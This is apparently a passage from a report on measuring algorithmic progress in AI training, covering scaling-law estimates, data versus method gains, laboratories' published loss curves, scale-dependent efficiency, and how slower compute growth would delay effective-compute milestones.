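If spending stopped rising, improvements in price-performance would still give each year's new chips about 1.49 times the computing power of the previous year's, for as long as that trend lasted. But C would grow much more slowly than in the illustrative case, so a one-time cut in C would cause a longer delay.

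## How fast algorithms improve and how this is measured

If growth in physical compute (C) slows, effective compute will depend more on algorithmic efficiency (A), which is much harder to measure. Researchers can estimate C from chip sales and electricity use, but they have to infer A by comparing models. When two models perform equally well and one took less computation to train, they attribute the difference to better methods. Their estimates of how fast A grows range from under 2x to about 60x a year, partly because they measure different things.

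### Training old and new models to one threshold

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress most directly, by re-implementing 15 popular open-source image classifiers. They found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew 1.7x a year. Both ends of the comparison are real training runs, so the figure involves no extrapolation.

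The estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends on the performance threshold used to measure it. Epoch AI explains why in its summary of a 2022 study of image classification by Erdil and Besiroglu. If the threshold is easy, an old design can reach it with a little extra computation, so newer designs seem to save little. If the threshold is hard, the old design might never reach it, and almost all of the improvement is attributed to better algorithms. The choice of threshold can change the estimate by about a factor of ten.

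### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one equation to many models. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and had the details they needed for 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its N parameters and amount D of training text, and let two of its terms shrink over time:

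L = L₀ + a·N^(−α)·e^(−u·t) + b·D^(−β)·e^(−v·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants u and v measure how fast each term shrinks when N and D stay the same. The first of these terms can also be written as a·(N·e^(u·t/α))^(−α), so a model trained at time t performs as if it had e^(u·t/α) times as many parameters. Its training text likewise counts for e^(v·t/β) times as much. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

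g_A = u/α + v/β

All four constants are estimated from noisy data, so their uncertainty carries over into g_A. In the preferred version of the model, the computation needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, which means A grows 2.7x a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is around 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to growth of between 1.8x and 5.3x a year.

The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and preferred those that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Versions in which newer methods make the scaling curve steeper, instead of only shifting it, did almost as well. The team therefore could not tell from the data whether A has the same value at all scales.

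The 3x in the illustrative case is close to this estimate, which forecasters have used widely. Its data end in 2023, so it is now a historical figure, and its method leaves out everything done to a model after pretraining.

### Dividing the credit

An equation like this can also estimate how much of the fall in loss came from more computation and how much from better algorithms, though the estimate depends on which is counted first.

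Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove starts at 1 and halves with every 100-fold increase in effective compute. If C grows 10,000-fold and A grows 100-fold, effective compute grows 1,000,000-fold, so this part of the loss halves three times, to 0.125.

| Order of counting | Fall credited to compute | Fall credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| Algorithms first | 0.375 | 0.500 |
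| Average | 0.563 | 0.313 |

Whichever input is counted first gets more credit, because it acts on a larger remaining loss. Both inputs grew together, so neither order is right. Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory, resolve this by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. In the example, compute gets 64 per cent of the credit and algorithms get 36 per cent.

If the removable loss were a single power of effective compute, as in the example, taking its logarithm would give a two-to-one split in any order. But the fitted equation adds separate terms for parameters and text, and taking the logarithm of their sum doesn't separate it into independent contributions.

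Using Shapley values, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45 per cent of progress in image classification to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to data. For language models up to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than algorithms had.

These shares are easy to misuse in an argument about slowing AI, because they divide up past progress and do not show how much less progress there would have been without one of the inputs. In the example, algorithms are credited with 36 per cent of the progress, but without any algorithmic progress the loss would still have fallen 86 per cent as much as it did.

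### Comparing models across benchmarks

Benchmark scores reflect training after pretraining, which loss leaves out. But models master benchmarks so quickly that old and new models often have no useful test in common. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and another group of colleagues linked many tests into one scale. Their model predicts each score from the model's capability c and the benchmark's difficulty d:

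expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(c − d)))

The constant s sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the scores together places two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks that were used. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. With capability on one scale, the team estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level was falling by about 6x a year.

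Ho reviewed this and other estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter and was not very confident in any of them. The estimates' error bars together span 1.1x to 300x a year. One of Ho's own papers relies on the plainly false assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill calculated that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

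A simpler comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Estimating how much computation the older GPT models would have needed to reach that score gives a rate of algorithmic improvement of 2x to 5x a year. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is around 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x.

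This uncertainty matters more for policies that slow the growth of C than for policies that reduce C once. Suppose C grows 4x a year, as in the illustrative case. Halving C once causes a delay of 3.5 months if A grows 2.7x a year and 2.3 months if A grows 10x, a difference of little more than a month. Halving the growth rate of C, to 2x a year, delays a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute by 14 months if A grows 2.7x a year, but by only 5 months if A grows 10x.

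### Why estimates of catching up are so high

The highest rates describe how fast the training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, researchers fit a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median line falls 16x a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives 57x, usually rounded to 60x.

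The individual lines range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest runs through six models released within seven months, and removing it lowers the weighted average from 57x to about 25x.

One critic objected that inefficient starting models drive the result. Many people in the field think xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weaker methods. When a more efficient developer later matches such a model, the line falls steeply even if the best methods have barely changed. Recalculating without these two models gave 44x for the weighted average and left the median at 16x. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause.

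The objection is still partly valid, because the data leave out closed models whose training compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including it would have removed Grok 3 from the record-holders and made that line less steep.

Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower knows the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of a stronger model. Developers may also tune later models to the benchmarks, or have them reason at length before answering, which moves computation from training to use. These rates help estimate how soon a developer with few chips can copy a capability. They are probably too high for the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from.

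### Better data or better models

Even a gain of 10x a year is hard to explain by algorithms in the ordinary sense. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would compound to a million-fold gain, yet Ho points out that the two models' designs do not look that different.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested one explanation directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and a public training dataset. They then trained recipes from some years on text from others, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training text varied, loss on a fixed text would have been misleading, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They repeated runs to reduce noise.

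At the largest scale, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

The 2019 data collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

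If the two gains multiply, they come to 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. That is well below most other estimates, perhaps because the experiment used only public methods, left out reinforcement learning and used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Some methods help more in larger runs. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of model research was to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. They also suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The split of 12.0x to 3.7x may therefore not hold at the frontier.

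Still, given the experiment, "algorithmic progress" seems a poor name for growth in A. In practice, A is a residual that covers anything that reduces the computation needed for a given performance, whether a new optimiser or a better filter for web pages.

Some of that residual comes from spending on data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over a billion dollars in a year. Some of the residual comes from computation that nobody counts in C. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made. A laboratory that uses its chips to generate training text for the next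 model also turns physical compute into measured efficiency.

The forum participant's five ways to slow algorithmic progress all concern researchers and their ideas. If data matters this much, a shortage of good text could also slow A without any policy. Patel and Han see no particular sign of this, but they did not test whether machine-generated text can make up for a limited supply of web text.

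### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Laboratories rarely publish the losses of their leading models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released them for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, which meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

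Two weeks later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve. The table gives some of the values from his charts, as listed in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
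| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company tests on its own code, so OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes are comparable. The scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

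Anthropic's curve shows a much weaker acceleration than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From then until the unreleased November model, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. Even that may overstate the acceleration, because the released models may have been finished some time before their release dates.

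OpenAI's sharp break may therefore have a cause specific to the company. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI is using up a backlog of research and compute, and it will flatten once the company has caught up. The slope could also have changed lastingly. Nine months of data cannot distinguish these explanations, just as a single year in the illustrative case could not distinguish a one-time halving of C from slower growth.

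Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens each contain more text to predict, so they raise a model's loss per token. An uncorrected change would hide some of the improvement before 2026 and make the later fall look faster by comparison. It could not have caused the later fall, because it happened in 2024.

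### What loss can and cannot separate

Comparing loss with capability scores helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

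That fits a guess that Redwood Research made in May 2025, well before either company published its losses. It put overall algorithmic progress at perhaps 4.5x a year, but progress measured by loss alone at somewhat under 3x, partly because developers had turned their attention to reinforcement learning and better data. An estimate of A from loss would have been too low for those years. In 2026 it may be too high, since the ECI has not accelerated as much as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use several output tokens.

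The gain in effective compute calculated from a fall in loss is very sensitive to the floor L₀, the loss that no amount of training would remove. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. If the loss above the floor falls as effective compute to the power of −0.063, the exponent in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, then effective compute grew 15-fold between the two models with a floor of zero and about 1,000-fold with a floor of 0.5.

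An exact figure for effective compute would not show how much came from computation (C) and how much from algorithmic efficiency (A). Doubling either lowers the loss by the same amount, and better data lowers it too. Separating the two factors requires knowing how much computation each training run used.

Anthropic's Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, whereas Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. A Claude model that outperforms Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute or less must do so through better methods and data. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

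The disclosure has gaps. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, but a reply to that post points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Anthropic gave an upper limit but no figures for individual models, so outsiders still cannot calculate a growth rate for A. Anthropic's rate also might not apply to other companies. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), though he cannot see their data.

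A laboratory may still need many chips even if its training run is small. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all depend on it. C measures the compute of a single run, so it excludes the compute used for experiments and may exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data.

Laboratories can estimate A much better than outsiders can, because they have scaling curves for their own earlier methods. Davidson describes how they probably do it, using invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that the company would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model with those methods. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with a factor of 3 from more computation and 3.3 from better methods.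 The company extrapolates by only a factor of ten, far less than comparisons across a decade require. But if the new methods work better in larger runs, their gain over the old ones would be less than 3.3x at 10²⁵ FLOP.

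## Efficiency gains that depend on the scale of training

The formula E = C × A works if a better method saves the same factor of computation in every training run, but some methods save more in larger runs. With these methods, a developer who buys more chips also gets a higher A from ideas that everyone already has, and a developer who loses chips loses some A too. The delays calculated earlier treated the two factors as independent, so they may give too little weight to C.

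### Two curves that move apart

Suppose that an old method reduces the removable part of the loss in proportion to C^(−0.05), and a new method reduces it in proportion to C^(−0.06). (These exponents are invented.) Suppose also that the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. To match the new method trained with C, the old one needs an amount of compute C_old that satisfies

(C_old / 10¹⁵)^0.05 = (C / 10¹⁵)^0.06

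Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C_old / C = (C / 10¹⁵)^0.2

The gain is 1x at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 10x at 10²⁰ and 100x at 10²⁵, although nobody has improved the new method along the way.

With an exponent of p for the old method and q for the new one, the gain grows as C^s, where s = q/p − 1. Effective compute, measured in units of the old method, grows as C^(1 + s), so halving C cuts E by more than half. If new ideas also raise efficiency at a fixed scale, at a logarithmic rate of b a year, then

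g_A = b + s × g_C

Slower growth in C reduces g_A through the last term, even if researchers find the same ideas on the same dates.

This can make algorithms seem to improve when they have not changed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives an example. Suppose developers switch to a better type of network in 2018, and from then until 2025 they change only the size of their training runs, which keep growing. If the new network's advantage over the old one grows tenfold with scale, the usual methods will measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018.

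### From LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments by a team mostly at MIT that looked for this effect in the history of language models. The experiments involved two kinds of network: the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time while keeping a running memory, and the transformer, which began replacing it in 2017 and processes all of a passage's tokens at once.

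The team started with ablations. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.43x, but together the changes yielded only 1.33x. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 16.66x but the measured gain was 6.28x. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore overestimate A.

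The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 6.28x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at a lower loss, which Epoch AI places at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer's curve was steeper, as in the invented example. The four later changes and the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting a network's parameters) barely altered the slope.

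The other large efficiency gain came from Chinchilla scaling, which increases model size and training text about equally as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues found this rule in 2022, and it is named after the model in their study. It corrected the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under Kaplan's rule, 100 times more compute meant about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text, while under Chinchilla scaling both grow roughly 10 times. The two rules give similar results around the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but in larger runs the old rule leaves models increasingly short of text. Chinchilla scaling gave an efficiency gain of 3.7x at the training scale of 2023 and nearly 10x at that of 2025.

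### The gain at a fixed scale

In the November 2025 version of the paper, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM reaches about 21,400x at the 2025 frontier. Switching to transformers accounts for 846x and Chinchilla scaling for nearly 10x. Together they make up 91 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same improvements yield only about 155x.

Sources disagree about the 155x figure. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* dates both totals from 2017 to 2025, which means efficiency doubles every 7 months when compute grows and every 13 months when it doesn't. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach, the paper's lead author, gives 155x as the total for 2012 to 2023, or 1.58x a year. One passage in the paper's first version puts progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP at 20x. The fitted curves support the larger figure. They give transformers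 a 91x advantage in the training runs of 2017, which used around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the paper's trend, and the smaller improvements multiply that by about 2.6.

Gundlach's paper gives a total efficiency gain of 6,930x from 2012 to 2023 with compute growing as it did, or 2.23x a year, compared with 1.58x a year at a fixed scale over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, 57 per cent of the gain would have occurred without the growth in compute.

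However, freezing training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP allows far more compute than they used in 2012. On the paper's trend, runs that year used only about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so this freeze is equivalent to letting compute grow until about 2016 and stopping it just before the transformer arrived. Nearly all of the 155x then comes from the transformer.

Much of the calculation is extrapolation. The transformers in the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, but the 21,400x gain applies near 10²³ FLOP, about a million times beyond the LSTM data. Even the 155x gain applies at a scale slightly outside the range of the LSTM experiments. The team calculated the Chinchilla gain from Hoffmann's formula, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's rule until then. They also used a fixed 2x gain from earlier studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many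 sub-networks for each token.

The LSTM curve could also be too pessimistic, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Small choices can matter a lot. For example, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

A revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which uses larger LSTMs, lowers the 2023 total from 6,930x to 3,360x, although the paper's ICML 2026 abstract gives the higher figure. In the revision, transformers and Chinchilla scaling still account for 88 per cent of the logarithmic gain. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate therefore looks more robust than any of the totals.

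Gundlach checked the fixed-scale rate against the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible. Progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026 was 1.61x a year, close to the paper's 1.58x. But from 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun implies 6.77x. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at the competition's scale, and the paper may have missed some improvements. The competition also keeps the training data fixed. Including better data and better use of it would raise the speedrun rate to about 2.2x a year, so progress at a fixed scale could be faster than the paper's estimate.

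### Sorting methods by their need for compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) sorts individual methods into two classes. Compute-independent methods give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent methods give large gains at high compute but help little, or even do harm, at low compute. From published results, the paper estimates gains of 20x to 50x for the transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts, both of which it classes as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods each gave gains of less than 2x. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the same team, attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods.

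These estimates mostly show that the compute-dependent methods give large gains, not that the gains rise with scale. To test whether they do, the team trained two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. The table gives each method's compute-equivalent gain over the plain model, where a value below 1x means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
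|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention skips some of these comparisons, and multi-query attention stores less data for them. Both gave a higher efficiency gain in the larger model, as the classification predicts, but by these figures neither gain exceeded 1x. The figures may be too low, because both methods ended the larger runs with a lower loss than the plain model, which by the team's definition should give a gain of at least 1x.

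The compute-independent methods fit the definition poorly too. Layer normalisation keeps the values inside the network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode the order of tokens. Combined with FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same attention calculation, they gave half as large a gain in the bigger model as in the smaller one. Two small models aren't enough to establish whether that decline continues. If it does, small experiments would mislead in the other direction, by overstating what a developer would gain at the frontier.

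The classes also mix savings in training with savings in running models. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that multi-query attention saves almost no training compute. They class it as compute-dependent largely because it makes large models cheaper to run. A chip shortage would affect that benefit through the cost of serving users, but would not change A as this report defines it for training.

The team did not test mixture-of-experts, whose gain the MIT paper had treated as fixed. Later evidence suggests that this gain also rises with scale. Forethought cites two scaling studies. One found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other found 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increases with training compute.

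A commenter under *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the MIT paper, suggests that earlier studies underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts because they trained these models on the same amount of text as ordinary transformers, when they need far more per active parameter. By the commenter's figures, a model that uses one in eight of its sub-networks gains about 3x, and one that uses one in 32 gains about 6x. The gain therefore rises as a model uses a smaller share of its sub-networks, but the figures don't show that it rises with compute. If it does depend on scale, the MIT paper's 91 per cent is too low.

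### Davidson's correction

The 21,400x figure compares recent models with an LSTM, so it includes all the growth in compute since researchers invented the transformer. Davidson argued in November 2026 that AI companies probably measure their progress over much shorter intervals, where scale dependence matters less. He was considering whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. Scale-dependent methods make this less likely, because training runs could no longer grow to bring out the methods' full benefit.

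When a company compares this year's model with one built using last year's methods, both use the transformer, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the result. Only methods added during the year can inflate the estimated efficiency gain, and only through one year's growth in compute.

Davidson proposes a test that would measure the remaining bias. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the company's 2026 methods were about 3.3x as efficient as its 2025 methods, but the 2026 run was three times as large. To run the test, the company trains a second model with the 2026 methods but only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at a constant scale is 2.5x. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the measured progress would then have happened without larger runs.

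Measuring more often shrinks the bias further. If a company compares its methods every three months, each new method's gain includes only three months of growth in compute. Davidson concludes that the effect is probably small, but his conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure progress. He asks them to publish the results of such tests.

His argument is strongest for a short slowdown. The test measures how much of one year's gain came from that year's growth in compute. If compute grew slowly for ten years, methods found in the tenth year would be used in far smaller training runs than otherwise, and could lose much more of their benefit than the test suggests. The argument is also less reassuring about public estimates of A. The 2.7x a year that Ho and colleagues found comes from models released over 11 years, during which training runs grew enormously.

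### What slower compute growth would cost

Scale dependence changes the delays in the illustrative case, where C grows 4x a year and A grows 3x. Suppose the 3x comes from comparisons with an old method and s is 0.4. The MIT paper's first figures imply roughly this value of s, since the gain rises from 155x at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 6,930x at 1.3 × 10²². Growth in compute then contributes 0.555 to g_A, and new ideas contribute the other 0.544. The table compares the delays in reaching a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

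| Change | Delay if A does not depend on C | Delay if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| C at half, once | 3.3 months | 4.7 months |
| g_C at half | 13 months | 21 months |
| C stops growing | 42 months | 119 months |
| Growth from new ideas at half | 9.5 months | 4.1 months |
| g_C and growth from new ideas at half | 33 months | 33 months |

Halving the growth rate of C lowers the growth of A from 3x to 2.3x a year, even though researchers find the same ideas. Under the MIT paper's revised figures, s would be closer to a third and this delay would be 20 months. The last row is the same in both columns because halving every source of growth doubles the wait, regardless of how much each source contributes.

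The choice of reference method changes A a great deal but doesn't affect these delays. The MIT paper gives an extreme case, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, over which the paper gives them a fixed 2x gain. In the table's case, a forecaster who used a present-day method as the reference would find A growing only about 1.5x a year, but would also need a smaller increase in effective compute to reach the same model, so the dates would be the same. Forecasts go wrong when someone takes a high value of g_A from comparisons with an old method and assumes it would continue if C stopped growing.

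A policy that slows only research achieves less when efficiency gains depend on scale, because growing compute makes the methods developers already use more valuable. Forethought adds that scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as training runs grow. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a poorly implemented one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. A scale-dependent method can look worthless in small tests, so a shortage of compute for experiments could also stop researchers from finding it.

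None of this determines s for future methods. Forethought points out that larger training runs may make possible kinds of improvement that do not work at all today, in which case past progress at a fixed scale is a poor guide in either direction. Recent progress also seems to depend less on larger runs than assumed in the table. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved during a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOP suggests the same.

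### Reinforcement learning and data

The experiments so far all measured pretraining loss, but much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Forethought thinks the gains from these methods probably also depend on scale, though it calls the question "deeply uncertain". The MIT team measured how the compute-equivalent gain from transformers changes with training compute, but no study has done the same for these methods.

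There are reasons to expect the gains from reinforcement learning to depend somewhat on scale. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so a model too weak to produce any has nothing to learn from. Small models also stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but that doing so became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. This is direct evidence that the gain from better algorithms depends on the scale of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how the gain varies with pretraining compute.

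If reinforcement learning only requires a minimum scale, a policy that slows growth in C would not remove the gain for developers whose models are already large enough. A gain that rises steadily with scale would instead fall further and further behind its original path.

It would be hard to design an experiment that tells these apart. Reinforcement learning comes last, after choices about data and pretraining that also affect the result. It is probably most valuable for helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on, and Forethought knows of no agreed public measure of how well it does this.

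The gains from better data may instead shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce, but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. This fits Patel and Han's suspicion that large models can learn from mediocre text. For such a method s is negative, so a developer with less compute would keep more of the gain, and slower growth in C would slow progress less than the table suggests.

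## How compute feeds algorithmic research

When training runs shrink, scale-dependent methods lose some of their value even if researchers find every idea on schedule. A reduction in chips may also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers have to train models to learn which of their ideas work. The forum participant who imagined "draconian controls" expected this second effect. The second effect depends on experiment compute (X), whereas scale dependence concerns the size of the final training run (C). A chip tax or shortage would probably reduce both X and C.

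### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of economic growth in which research produces ideas and ideas may get harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, applies it to AI, with experiment compute as the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency (A) rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling X doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling X raises the speed by 41 per cent, perhaps because experiments run side by side partly repeat each other. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed amount of experiment compute raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it raises A by the same absolute amount every year,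 so the percentage shrinks as A grows.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A ∝ X^λ / A^β

With X fixed and β above 0, A keeps rising but its growth rate keeps falling. If X grows at a constant rate, the top of the fraction grows at λ × g_X a year and the bottom at β × g_A. When the top grows faster, g_A rises, which speeds up the bottom until the two match. When the top grows more slowly, g_A falls until they match. In the long run, therefore,

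g_A = (λ/β) × g_X

In the illustrative case, suppose experiment compute X grows 4x a year, as C does. For A to grow 3x a year, λ/β must be 0.79. Algorithmic progress then stays at that rate only if experiment compute keeps quadrupling every year.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

The paper combines this equation with the relationship between effective compute and the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete. It assumes that C and X stay in proportion to a company's total research and training compute. Then

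growth of the time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

If the first two factors are constant, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon. The paper infers that they are constant because the time horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

If the elasticity is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute among models trained with the same methods, with the same slope for different methods. The team tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after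 allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The larger Llama models had no more training text than the smaller ones, so their extra compute helped less than usual. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent.

The test holds algorithms fixed, so it supports the model's account of how effective compute increases capability, but it can't show whether experiment compute improves algorithms.

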